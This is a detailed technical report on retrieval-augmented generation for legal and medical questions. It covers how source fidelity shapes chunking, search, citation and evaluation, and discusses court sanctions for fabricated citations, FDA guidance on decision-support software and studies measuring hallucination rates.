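# Retrieval-augmented generation for legal and medical questions: how the need for faithful sourcing shapes the system

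## How the system works and what law and medicine require of it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for answering questions with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The system searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the question and gives it to the model, which uses it to write an answer. Without the search, the model has only what Johnston's *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)* calls "parametric memory", the facts and patterns that training left in its billions of numerical settings. That memory is broad, but a model cannot reliably name the source of anything in it, and adding new law or new drug data requires costly retraining. Researchers at Facebook AI described RAG in 2020, using Wikipedia as the document collection.

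Law and medicine seem well suited to retrieval-augmented generation because both professions already keep large, well-edited collections of documents. Lawyers and clinicians also need more from an answer than most users do. They need source fidelity, meaning that every cited source exists, applies to the question and supports the statement that cites it.

### Two questions, stage by stage

The legal example is a filing deadline. A consumer discovers in August 2021 that a credit reporting agency has violated the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US federal statute, and asks how long they have to sue. Section 1681p of title 15 of the US Code gives two years from the discovery of the violation or five years from the violation itself, whichever ends earlier. The time to sue therefore runs out in August 2023, or earlier if the violation happened before August 2018. The facts are slightly simplified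 from a real dispute. Robert Fletcher contested an account with the agency Experian in January and August 2021 and sued in January 2024. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that he had sued too late, at least against Experian.

The medical example is finding a suitable daily dose of gabapentin, a drug for seizures and nerve pain, for an adult with kidney disease whose creatinine clearance is 40 millilitres a minute. Creatinine clearance estimates how fast the kidneys filter the blood. Gabapentin leaves the body through the kidneys, so it builds up when they work slowly. A table in the drug's US label gives a range of 900 to 3,600 milligrams a day, in three doses, for a clearance of 60 or more, and 400 to 1,400 milligrams a day, in two doses, for a clearance of 30 to 59.

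Before anyone asks either question, engineers first split the documents into passages, or chunks, often of a few hundred words each. They do this because a search for one rule works badly on a 90-page opinion, and because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. That limit is called the context window, and engineers measure it in tokens, the short words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Even a window of a million tokens holds only a small fraction of a national case-law collection. Where they cut matters, because a cut in the middle of section 1681p can leave a passage with a five-year limit and no sign that a shorter one may apply. A cut through the gabapentin table can separate "400 to 1,400" from the kidney function it belongs to.

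The system then indexes the passages so that they can be searched. A keyword index records which passages contain which words. Alternatively, a separate model can turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often hundreds or thousands long. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and a vector database stores them.

When the question arrives, keyword search scores each passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight, so that "1681p" counts for far more than "date". Embedding search turns the question into a list of numbers too and looks for the nearest passages. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space. For a question *q* and a passage *p*:

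similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Embeddings can match the question "how long do I have to sue a credit bureau" to the statute even though the two share hardly a word, which keyword search struggles to do. But embeddings blur exact identifiers, which keyword search handles well. A neighbouring section number or a drug of the same class may have almost the same embedding as the right one. Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the results.

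The merged list may hold fifty or a hundred candidates, too many and too mixed to use directly. For the deadline question, it might contain section 1681p, the footnote from *Fletcher*, and a provision of the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a related statute that allows one year from the violation. A re-ranker, a second, slower model, processes the question together with each candidate, scores the pair, and reorders the list. Engineers apply it only to the candidates because it has to process every pair for each new question, whereas the passage embeddings are computed in advance.

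The software then assembles a prompt from the top few labeled passages, the user's question, and instructions, typically to answer only from the passages, cite them by label, and say when they contain no answer. The model generates its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and picks one. A passage with the words "2 years after the date of discovery" makes "two years" very likely to come next, but does not rule out "one year", because parametric memory still influences each choice. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, point to conflicts between a special rule and a general one as a likely source of error. The model may have seen far more text about the general rule in training, and may follow that rule instead of the retrieved passage.

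Citation is the last stage, and the name promises more than the mechanism delivers. In the common design the model writes a passage label next to a statement and the software turns the label into a link. The label is itself a string of predicted tokens. A working link therefore shows that the document is in the database, which is worth something, but a reader still has to open it to find out whether it supports the sentence. (Some systems add the citations afterwards, by searching for a passage that matches each sentence. The same caution applies.)

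### What a lawyer answers for

The answer "August 2023" would satisfy the client in the first example, but a court expects more because the lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for each authority it cites.

The first widely reported American failure was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Elrod recounts that a brief written with ChatGPT cited seven cases that did not exist, one of them attributed to a panel that included a real Fifth Circuit judge. Courts have since become much less patient. In March 2026, Judge Bush (2026), writing for the Sixth Circuit in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in the briefs of two Tennessee lawyers. The court fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees and double costs. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that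 the court did not expressly find that AI had produced the citations, but a lawyer's duty to check them is the same either way. Bush adopted a California court's rule that no filing should contain any citation, from AI or anywhere else, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified".

A database lookup would have exposed the nonexistent decisions in *Whiting*, but the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), decided three weeks later, poses a harder problem for builders of RAG systems. A court-appointed lawyer had staff upload case documents to CoCounsel, the AI platform of the legal database Westlaw, and then worked for six hours on the draft brief it produced. The three citations that troubled the judges all referred to real authorities, but the quotations attributed to them appeared neither there nor in any other authority the judges could find. The brief also claimed that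 an earlier decision had reversed a longer sentence for a defendant's leadership role, when the court had upheld it. The judges removed the lawyer from the case, refused him payment and sent the opinion on for possible discipline. They wrote that he was not absolved by the authorities being real. The opinion does not identify where inside CoCounsel the false quotations arose, so it is weak evidence about RAG as a technique, but it strongly suggests that a system doesn't meet the legal standard if it guarantees only that its sources exist.

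Elrod describes the same shift from fake cases to false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases. The reply brief in *Fletcher* contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. It cost its author $2,500, partly because she was not candid about how it came about.

None of this rests on special AI law. The Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the idea because existing rules already required accurate filings, and issued a reminder instead. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) similarly applies the ordinary duties of competence, candour and supervision to generative AI, with the amount of checking depending on the tool and the task. The *Farris* court cited that opinion, and cited Magesh and colleagues for the point that lawyers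 still need to take care when a tool comes from a trusted vendor. Magesh and colleagues had found errors in a substantial share of answers from the commercial tools they tested. Others have since preferred explicit rules. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, contain one guideline on verifying AI-assisted work and another on candour and court submissions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules under which filings must verify that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited". That wording covers two of the three parts of source fidelity and leaves the third, whether the authority still applies, to the lawyer's general duties.

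The number of known failures is growing fast. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions on AI-invented content. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it held an estimated 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The software vendor Vaquill reported that it listed 2,184 by 10 October 2026. The database only includes cases in which somebody noticed the invented content and a court responded, so it doesn't measure how often the tools err or how often lawyers miss the errors.

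### What a clinician must be able to review

In American medicine, the sourcing requirement comes from the regulation of software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat can count as one. A 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from devices. It must work from medical information such as patient records, studies and guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision. The fourth criterion, the most important here, is that the professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

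This is a condition for exempting software from device regulation, not a rule of conduct for doctors, and clinicians are not fined for leaving a source unread. Still, it gives developers a fairly concrete specification. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a tool that advises professionals on using a prescription drug in line with the current version of its approved label, though a tool that gives patients the same advice remains a device. The gabapentin question could fit the exempt example if the tool also meets the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that developers meet that criterion by identifying the sources, for instance guidelines "with the date or version", and describing in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations and on what data. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing or look wrong.

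For the patient with a clearance of 40, "400 to 1,400 milligrams a day" is correct but not enough. The clinician also needs the label version, the table row, the clearance value the system used, and a warning if the record lacks that value. A single dose range may also fail the third criterion, because the FDA holds that software fails it by issuing a specific treatment directive. The agency does not intend to enforce this where only one option is clinically appropriate.

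The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, since the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its recommendation. It also expects urgency to increase automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) observes that the agency left the term "time critical" undefined, so it is unclear where urgency begins. Citations in a RAG system help only if somebody can check them in the time available. Twenty links under a dose recommendation may well be worse than one link to the right row, and the FDA warns against information overload.

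### Why the sources are difficult

In law, the passage that most resembles the question is often not the right one. Magesh and colleagues give several reasons. The applicable rule differs between jurisdictions and periods, and text from the right place and time may still not apply because some special condition is unmet. A passage's wording may not show any of this, yet most retrieval systems select by wording. A novel question may also have no set of documents that settles it.

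In *TRW v. Andrews* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that the two-year period in section 1681p generally started even if the consumer had not discovered the violation. Congress rewrote the section in 2003 so that the two-year period starts on discovery. A search for the deadline could still easily put *TRW* near the top, since it is a real decision on the same question and section. A builder might sensibly rank higher courts first, because a Supreme Court decision binds every federal court, while a Fifth Circuit decision binds federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi but not in Tennessee. That ranking would push the outdated case further up.

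Commercial tools have made errors of this kind. When Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI about abortion law, it applied the "undue burden" standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned, but the answer relied on that case's description of *Casey*. A filter that removes overruled decisions would have let the passage through, and only a system that follows the citations inside a document could have caught the error. Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph on filing deadlines in the federal bankruptcy rules. Similarity search always returns the nearest passage, even if it is a poor match, and when the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real case by someone else.

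Even a complete passage from a statute can leave out part of the law, because statutes rely on cross-references. Section 1681p, for example, sets a time limit that runs from the violation "that is the basis for such liability", but other sections of the Act determine which violations create liability.

Medical sources go out of date more gradually, with no fixed day on which new knowledge replaces old, so contradictory sources may both have standing for a while. Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues (2025), in *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures*, report an estimate by Shigeto Yonemura, a doctor and professor of medical law, that about a fifth of authoritative medical material (textbooks, papers, guidelines) becomes outdated within five years. A clinician choosing a dose today wants the newest version, but a court may also need an older one. In Japanese malpractice cases,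 judges assess negligence by the medical knowledge at the time of treatment, but causation by the latest knowledge at the close of the hearing. One lawsuit can therefore require two editions of the same guideline, so the system has to keep superseded documents. Ishihara and colleagues propose recording when each source became valid and when it ceased to be. They have not yet built or tested this, but I think it would add little more than two fields per document.

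A passage with the right drug and the right clearance can still be wrong for the patient. The gabapentin table covers people aged 12 and over, and those on haemodialysis need an extra dose after each session. Similar drug names can also lead to the wrong passage. Keyword search separates hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, from hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, as long as the user spells the name correctly. Gabapentin and gabapentin enacarbil are harder to separate. They are different compounds with different doses, but the second name contains the whole word "gabapentin" and the two labels discuss much the same subjects, so keyword search and embeddings can both confuse them.

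### What each requirement favours

Each of these requirements suggests a way to build part of the pipeline. These suggestions are plausible engineering guesses, and the right-hand column of the table gives the hypothesis that evidence would have to support for each one.

| Requirement | Choice it favours | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A rule stays with its exceptions, a dose with its row and column | Split at sections and tables, and keep headings attached | Fewer answers omit a condition |
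| Exact section numbers and drug names | Hybrid search | Fewer near-miss passages reach the model |
| The source applies to this court, date and patient | Filters on jurisdiction, validity dates and patient group | Fewer answers cite real but inapplicable sources |
| The governing text comes first | A re-ranker | The right passage reaches the prompt more often |
| Quotations and figures match the source | Low temperature (rarely picking improbable words) or copying text directly | Fewer invented quotations and altered numbers |
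| Each citation supports its statement | A check of every claim after generation | Fewer correct answers rest on the wrong source |
| No adequate source exists | Refusal | Fewer unsupported claims, at the price of fewer answers |

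## What counts as a supported claim and how it is measured

Researchers need to define an error before they can measure whether a design choice makes errors rarer. The usual term is "hallucination", which vendors of legal tools have used in at least three ways. Magesh and colleagues found one Thomson Reuters executive who seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, and another who meant responses that sound plausible but are completely false. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. A tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, even when the case was irrelevant to the question.

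### Grading a whole answer

In Magesh and colleagues' study, legally trained graders first mark each answer correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then check the citations in each correct answer and mark the answer grounded, misgrounded or ungrounded. The table applies this scheme to the study's sample question, whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| Grade | Meaning | Sample answer | Overall label |
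|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, grounded | The key statements cite sources that support them and apply | Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognised the right | Accurate |
| Correct, misgrounded | The answer is right, but a cited source does not support it or does not apply | Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case on police questioning | Hallucinated |
| Correct, ungrounded | The key statements have no citation | Yes, with no source | Incomplete |
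| Incorrect | The answer contains a factual error | No | Hallucinated |
| Refusal | The tool declines, or replies with something irrelevant | A request to try another question | Incomplete |

One factual error makes the whole answer incorrect, but an answer that leaves out half of the question still counts as correct if what it says is accurate. Long answers are therefore more likely to be marked incorrect. Westlaw's tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three legal products tested and also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI.

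An ungrounded answer counts as incomplete because it makes no false statement about a source. Magesh and colleagues consider misgrounded answers, which do make such false statements, potentially more dangerous than an invented case because the errors are harder to spot.

This grading takes legal judgement, and graders sometimes disagree. A fourth grader, working only from the written instructions, re-graded 48 responses and gave 85.4% of them the same overall label as the original grader. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.77. That is good agreement for open-ended legal answers, but a gap of a few percentage points between two tools could still reflect disagreement between graders.

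### Faithful to the wrong authority

In computer science, "grounded" usually refers to faithfulness, which means that an answer keeps to the documents supplied, whether or not they are the right ones. Source fidelity is a stricter standard, which a perfectly faithful answer can fail to meet.

Lexis+ AI stated that police in California may search a car for a hidden wallet when the driver cannot produce identification. It described *Arturo D.* as a case that upheld such a search, but linked to *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned *Arturo D.* A court that overrules a case normally describes it first, so *Lopez* is a likely source for an account of the old rule. LexisNexis has published little about what its model receives, but if the search returned that account, the statements about *Arturo D.* could all match the passage and score perfectly on a faithfulness test. Anyone relying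 on the answer would still follow a rule that the cited decision had abandoned. Magesh and colleagues graded the answer a hallucination.

The medical equivalent is a dose copied exactly from a superseded label.

### Checking claim by claim

A grade for the whole answer does not distinguish one error from ten, so many researchers check each claim separately, usually with a language model. Suppose a system's model receives the gabapentin label's dosing table and a sentence on how the kidneys clear the drug. The system then answers the gabapentin question: "The kidneys clear gabapentin from the body. At a creatinine clearance of 40, the label gives 400 to 1,400 milligrams a day, in three doses. Most patients tolerate the drug well."

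The software first splits the answer into claims. Here there are four: the kidneys clear the drug, the range is 400 to 1,400 milligrams, the patient takes it in three doses, and most patients tolerate it well. The software then compares each claim with the evidence, a task called natural language inference, and gives it one of three labels. "Entailed" means that the claim must be true if the evidence is, as with the claims about the kidneys and the range. "Contradicted" means that the evidence rules the claim out, as with the claim about three doses, since the table gives two. "Neutral" covers everything else, including the claim about tolerance, which may be true but can't be confirmed or ruled out from the passage.

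Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors before any claim is compared with the evidence. A claim has to keep its negations, doubts and conditions, because "reduces the symptom" and "reduces the symptom when taken with food" need different evidence. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, inspected 50 sets of claims that small models had extracted from medical answers. In 12 sets the model had split one fact into several overlapping claims, in 8 it had merged separate facts, and in 3 it had added a claim that the answer never made. They regard the overlapping claims as harmless, which is true for finding errors but not quite for counting them, since extra copies of a supported claim lower the share of unsupported ones.

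Results for legal text are similar. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested systems on 317 questions about the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and Luxembourg's civil code, and had a legal expert review 968 extracted claims. They report extraction accuracy of at least 98%. But their dataset lists only 838 of the 968 claims (87%) as valid, and they calculated the higher figures from smaller totals.

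Once every claim has a label, the rates are simple. Take *N* answers. Answer *i* contains *m*ᵢ claims, of which *u*ᵢ are unsupported (neutral or contradicted) and *c*ᵢ are contradicted. Then:

claim-level rate = Σ*u*ᵢ / Σ*m*ᵢ

answer-level rate = (number of answers with *u*ᵢ ≥ 1) / *N*

strict claim-level rate = Σ*c*ᵢ / Σ*m*ᵢ

strict answer-level rate = (number of answers with *c*ᵢ ≥ 1) / *N*

The gabapentin answer has a claim-level rate of 2 in 4 and a strict rate of 1 in 4, and it counts as flawed in both answer-level rates. Some researchers calculate the rate for each answer and then average the rates, which gives a claim in a short answer more weight than one in a long answer.

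### Why a low claim rate can leave many flawed answers

If an answer contains *n* claims, and each is unsupported with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance that all of them are supported is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The expected share of flawed answers is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1.5% and *n* = 18, the chance that an answer has no unsupported claims is 0.985¹⁸, or about 0.76, so about 24% of answers contain at least one. With 5 claims the share would be 7%, and with 50 it would be 53%. To keep flawed answers to 1% at 18 claims each, a system could make only about one unsupported claim in 1,800. A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for all of it, so the answer-level rate is closer to what the profession cares about.

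The values 1.5% and 18 come from a real system. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), a follow-up to their benchmark, reports that GPT-5 with keyword search averaged 17.9 claims per answer on the GDPR questions, with 1.5% of claims unsupported. Of the 149 answers, 30 (20.1%) had at least one unsupported claim, somewhat below the predicted 24%, mainly because errors cluster. Half of those 30 answers had more than one unsupported claim, whereas about one in eight would if errors were independent. Answers also varied greatly in length, which lowers the share a little further.

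The same study shows why neither rate is enough alone. GPT-4 with embedding search produced flawed answers on the GDPR 20.1% of the time, the same as GPT-5, but its claim-level rate was 3.0%, twice that of GPT-5. The answer-level rates matched only because GPT-4's answers were much shorter, averaging 6.9 claims. A developer could improve a system's answer-level rate by shortening its answers, which may or may not suit the user.

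### Supported by what?

Whether a claim is supported depends on the evidence it is compared with, and studies choose different evidence. Das and colleagues compared the same answers with both the retrieved passages and a reference answer that GPT-4 had drafted and the expert had approved. The figures below are for GPT-4 with keyword search on the GDPR questions.

| Evidence | Share of claims unsupported | Weakness of the test |
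|---|---|---|
| The reference answer | 45.7% | Penalises true details that the reference omits |
| The retrieved passages | 7.6% | Accepts passages that are outdated or do not apply |
| Either of the two | 2.9% | Accepts a claim with support from the wrong place |

The same system can therefore look very bad or very good depending on the evidence its claims are checked against. The gap between 7.6% and 2.9% consists of claims that matched the reference answer but none of the passages. These claims were presumably correct, but the model had supplied them from parametric memory, so they would pass a check for factual accuracy and fail one for faithfulness to the passages.

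The 45.7% needs careful interpretation because Das and colleagues count claims outside the reference answer as incorrect. The passages entailed most of these claims, and a claim that follows from the text of the GDPR does not misread it. Das and colleagues conclude that models tend to misinterpret or over-generalise relevant passages, but a likelier explanation is that the answers, which averaged 13.5 claims, went into more detail than the reference did.

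Magesh and colleagues judge answers against the law itself, as their graders understood it. Of the standards described here, this comes closest to source fidelity, but it is by far the slowest to apply because a person with legal training has to read every answer and its sources. A rate of 3% in one study and 17% in another may reflect the choice of evidence more than any difference between the systems.

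For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, Das and colleagues report an ordinary answer-level rate of 8.3% and a strict rate of 16.6%. The strict rate could not be higher if both came from the same comparison, because every contradicted claim is also unsupported. The strict rates are probably based on different evidence, so readers should not treat them as the more serious subset of the ordinary ones.

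### Adding medical knowledge to the test

Checking against passages works badly when the passages leave out something important. Ji and colleagues give the example "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections". In such children aspirin can lead to Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness of the brain and liver. The retrieved text did not mention the syndrome, and the automatic checker gave the claim a 0.93 probability of being entailed. (Strictly, silence about a danger does not entail safety, so the checker had also made an ordinary mistake.)

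Their tool, MedRAGChecker, adds a second opinion from a knowledge graph, a database of drugs, diseases and other medical entities joined by labelled links such as "treats" or "causes". The tool looks up the two entities in a claim and scores from 0 to 1 how plausible the stated relation is. It then combines the text score *t* with the graph score *g* as log-odds, where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)):

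logit(*combined*) = *β* · logit(*t*) + (1 − *β*) · logit(*g*)

The aspirin claim had a graph score of 0.05 and a combined score of 0.18, which was low enough to reject it. *β* works out to about 0.26 from those scores, so the graph had roughly three times the weight of the text.

Giving the graph so much influence is risky, because every graph has gaps and weak links. The tool therefore uses the combined score only when the text score is above 0.7 and the graph score is below 0.3, meaning that the text seems to support a claim that the graph strongly counts against. It did this for 12.3% of the claims it could link to the graph and kept the text score for the rest.

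Ji and colleagues tested the method on answers from three medical models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, across four sets of questions. Their "hallucination rate" counts only contradicted claims, so it corresponds to the strict claim-level rate. With the text check alone, the rate was 29.2%. Adding a graph built for finding new uses for drugs, which covered 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims, raised it to 34.2%. Adding BioPortal, a hub of medical vocabularies that covered 94.2% of the pairs, lowered it to 25.2%. They attribute the difference mainly to coverage, since a graph that lacks the relevant link can make a sound claim look false.

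The size of these effects is doubtful, because the results for the individual models average 19.9%, 21.1% and 15.0%, which match the headline figures in direction but not in size. The rule for using the graph can only lower a claim's score, so on its own it should never turn a rejected claim into an accepted one. Yet with BioPortal the share of entailed claims rose for all three models. Some other step, perhaps the way the tool rescales its scores before choosing a label, must account for part of the improvement.

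The comparison with human judgement has a similar flaw. Ji and colleagues report that, on claims where the text check and the combined check disagreed about entailment, annotators agreed with the combined check 69.8% of the time and with the text check 63.4%. These figures should add up to 100%, because with only two possible verdicts, exactly one check can match the annotator on each claim.

The graph's effect varied by subject. It corrected the text check in 72% of 47 disagreements about side effects and 68% of 63 about treatments, but only 51% of 31 about genes and diseases. It made the result worse in 23% of 58 disagreements about lifestyle and general guidance. A graph probably helps with claims about drugs, where a missed contraindication can hurt someone, but how much it helps is unclear.

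### How far to trust automatic judges

Most claim-level rates depend on a model's labels, so labelling errors become errors in the rates. Das and colleagues compared the legal expert's labels for 838 claims with those from RefChecker, a checking tool running on a 2023 version of GPT-4. RefChecker did reasonably well on entailed claims, with an F1 score (combining how many it found and how many of its findings were right) of 78.6% for the GDPR and 85.7% for the civil code.

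RefChecker's F1 scores for contradictions were 4.4% on the GDPR and 28.1% on the civil code. The expert had marked seven contradicted claims for the GDPR, and the published percentages imply that RefChecker found one of them and raised about 37 false alarms. For the civil code, it found 8 of 24 and raised 25 false alarms. Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but these results are poor enough to make any strict rate from the same checker hard to believe.

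Even a fairly accurate judge distorts the measured rate of unsupported claims when the true rate is low. If 1.5% of claims are unsupported, a judge that catches all of them but also wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims will report about 3.5%. RefChecker failed to recognise 27% of the GDPR claims that the expert considered entailed. The published rates of unsupported claims for whole systems are much lower than that error alone would produce, probably because a claim counts as supported if the checker finds support for it in any of ten passages or in the reference answer. Checking against more texts reduces false alarms, but it also makes the checker more likely to accept an unsupported claim.

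The result can depend heavily on which model judges the claims. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 label the same claims against the same evidence. The two models agreed on 96.2% of labels for questions drawn from research abstracts. On MedRedQA, a set of patients' questions from Reddit, they agreed on 32.1%, with a kappa of 0.13, barely better than chance. GPT-4.1 labelled 48.0% of one medical model's claims on MedRedQA as contradicted, while GPT-4o labelled 4.5% that way.

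Faithfulness scores also depend on the checking tool. On another set of consumer health questions, Ji and colleagues ran three tools on one model's answers. MedRAGChecker gave a faithfulness score of 82.5%, while two widely used general-purpose tools, RAGAS and RAGChecker, gave 74.9% and 70.8%. Someone comparing two published systems scored with different tools could easily mistake a gap of this size for progress.

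The most discouraging result is that automatic scores for summaries of clinical trials had essentially no correlation with a human annotator's ratings for unsupported claims (*r* = −0.058, *p* = 0.686). *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarise 200 trials for doctors, patients and insurers, and a small entailment model to score each sentence against the trial record. One annotator also rated 51 of the outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average rating was lowest for unsupported claims, at 1.55. The entailment scores correlated weakly with the overall human rating (*r* = 0.304).

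Williams explains this by noting that a plausible addition can still get a normal entailment score if it contradicts nothing in the record. But a good entailment model should label such an addition neutral, so the result may reflect the weaknesses of this model more than those of entailment tests in general. Average scores were only 0.16 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that the model recognised little support even where it existed. With only 51 ratings, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.33 and 0.22, but even 0.22 would be too weak for a safety check.

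The study's main finding was that adding retrieved research abstracts to the prompt raised the average entailment score by 0.0125, a statistically significant gain. Because the score did not track unsupported claims, the gain is not evidence that the summaries contained fewer of them.

Automatic judges are still useful for comparing two versions of one system, with the judge, questions and evidence held fixed. Ji and colleagues found that both GPT judges ranked the medical models in the same order on research-style questions, even though the absolute rates differed. Measuring absolute rates requires a sample checked by hand, preferably by more than one expert. It also helps if the judge is unrelated to the system under test. In the legal benchmark, GPT-4 wrote the questions, answered them alongside other models, and powered the checker. A model from late 2026 might well be a better judge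 than any of these, but none of the studies tested one.

### What medical studies check

Most medical studies of RAG do not measure faithfulness. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, August 2026) reviewed 157 studies that appeared between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. Only 41 of them (26.1%) evaluated grounding or faithfulness, defined there as whether the retrieved evidence supported the output. That figure excludes studies that only compared answers with an external standard, such as an exam key. A system can do well on that comparison while ignoring the passages it retrieved.

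Fewer studies made finer checks. Seventeen (10.8%) verified individual claims or statements, and nine (5.7%) tested how the system handled conflicting evidence. Twelve (7.6%) checked whether citations were correct, meaning that the source existed, was accurate and supported the answer. This citation check comes close to source fidelity, but it does not explicitly require that the source be current or apply to the patient.

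Few studies reported how reliable their judges were. People evaluated the output in 94 studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the raters agreed. Language models served as judges in 41 studies, and 15 of those described steps to control the judge's bias.

Zhao and colleagues counted what studies reported, so some teams may have checked more than they wrote down. But the review's search terms included "grounding", "faithfulness" and "hallucination", which favours studies that address these topics. The share of all medical RAG studies that test faithfulness is probably lower than 26.1%.

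## Splitting documents into passages

Later stages of the pipeline can do little to repair a bad split. If a rule and its exception end up in different passages, the prompt includes the exception only when the passage containing it also ranks high enough.

### Four ways to cut a statute

Suppose a system has to index this section of an invented Tenancy Act:

> Section 12. Return of deposits
>
> (1) A landlord must return a tenant's deposit within 30 days after the tenancy ends.
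>
> (2) The landlord must pay the deposit by bank transfer.
>
> (3) Subsection (1) does not apply while the tenant owes rent.

Fixed-size splitting cuts the text after a set number of characters, words or tokens, even mid-sentence. With a limit of 25 words, the first passage ends at "The landlord must pay", and the exception in subsection (3) falls in the second. If a tenant with unpaid rent asks when the deposit is due, the search probably finds the first passage and the model answers "within 30 days", which is faithful to the passage but wrong for this tenant. The second passage would correct the answer, but it is harder to find because it doesn't say what subsection (1) requires or which Act it belongs to.

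Engineers often make neighbouring passages overlap, so that a sentence split at a boundary still appears whole in one of them. In *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Stankovic (2026) repeats 50 tokens between fixed-size passages of 512 tokens. Overlap would not help with section 12, because the rule and its exception span 36 words, counting the subsection numbers, and no 25-word passage can hold both.

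Recursive splitting divides a document at natural breaks. It first splits the text into paragraphs, then splits any paragraph over the limit into sentences, and joins short neighbouring pieces that fit within the limit together. Section 12 becomes two passages, one with the heading and subsection (1) and the other with subsections (2) and (3). This keeps every sentence whole but still puts the exception in a different passage from the rule.

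Semantic splitting computes an embedding for each sentence and starts a new passage where the similarity between neighbouring sentences drops below a threshold, such as a cosine similarity of 0.8. Subsections (1) and (2) both concern a landlord and a deposit, but subsection (3) is mostly a cross-reference and shares little wording with the rule it limits, so this method is quite likely to start a new passage there.

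Structure-based splitting uses the document's numbering and headings to make each section a passage. It is the only one of the four methods that reliably keeps section 12 together. It also takes the most preparation, because somebody has to write a parser, a program that recognises where each section starts.

Simple splitting methods can break up many sections of a statute. In *NitiBench*, Akarajaradwong, Pothavorn and colleagues (2025) tested such methods on Thai financial laws, using passages of a few hundred characters. On average across their settings, cutting by character count left 67.5% of sections with no passage that contained the whole section. The figure was 50.4% for recursive splitting and 41.7% for cutting at line breaks. The best single setting, line breaks with a limit of 553 characters, still broke up 32.3% of sections, though longer passages would break up fewer.

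Tables need separate treatment. For the hepatitis C assistant in *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation* (2025), researchers turned tables of drug interactions into text lists by hand before splitting the documents. The gabapentin table would need a similar conversion, with the creatinine clearance repeated beside each dose.

### Small passages or large ones

Small passages make citations precise, because they point the reader to a few lines instead of a page. They also contain less irrelevant text that could worsen the model's answer. But they are more likely than large passages to omit the conditions and definitions that a rule depends on.

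Measuring this trade-off requires a test that specifies exactly which words answer each question. In *LegalBench-RAG*, Pipitone and Houir Alami (2024) built one from four existing datasets in which legal experts had marked the relevant text.

| Documents | Number | Average length in characters | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreements | 95 | 10,673 | 946 |
| Privacy policies of apps | 7 | 25,266 | 194 |
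| Commercial contracts | 462 | 55,827 | 4,042 |
| Merger agreements | 150 | 351,476 | 1,676 |

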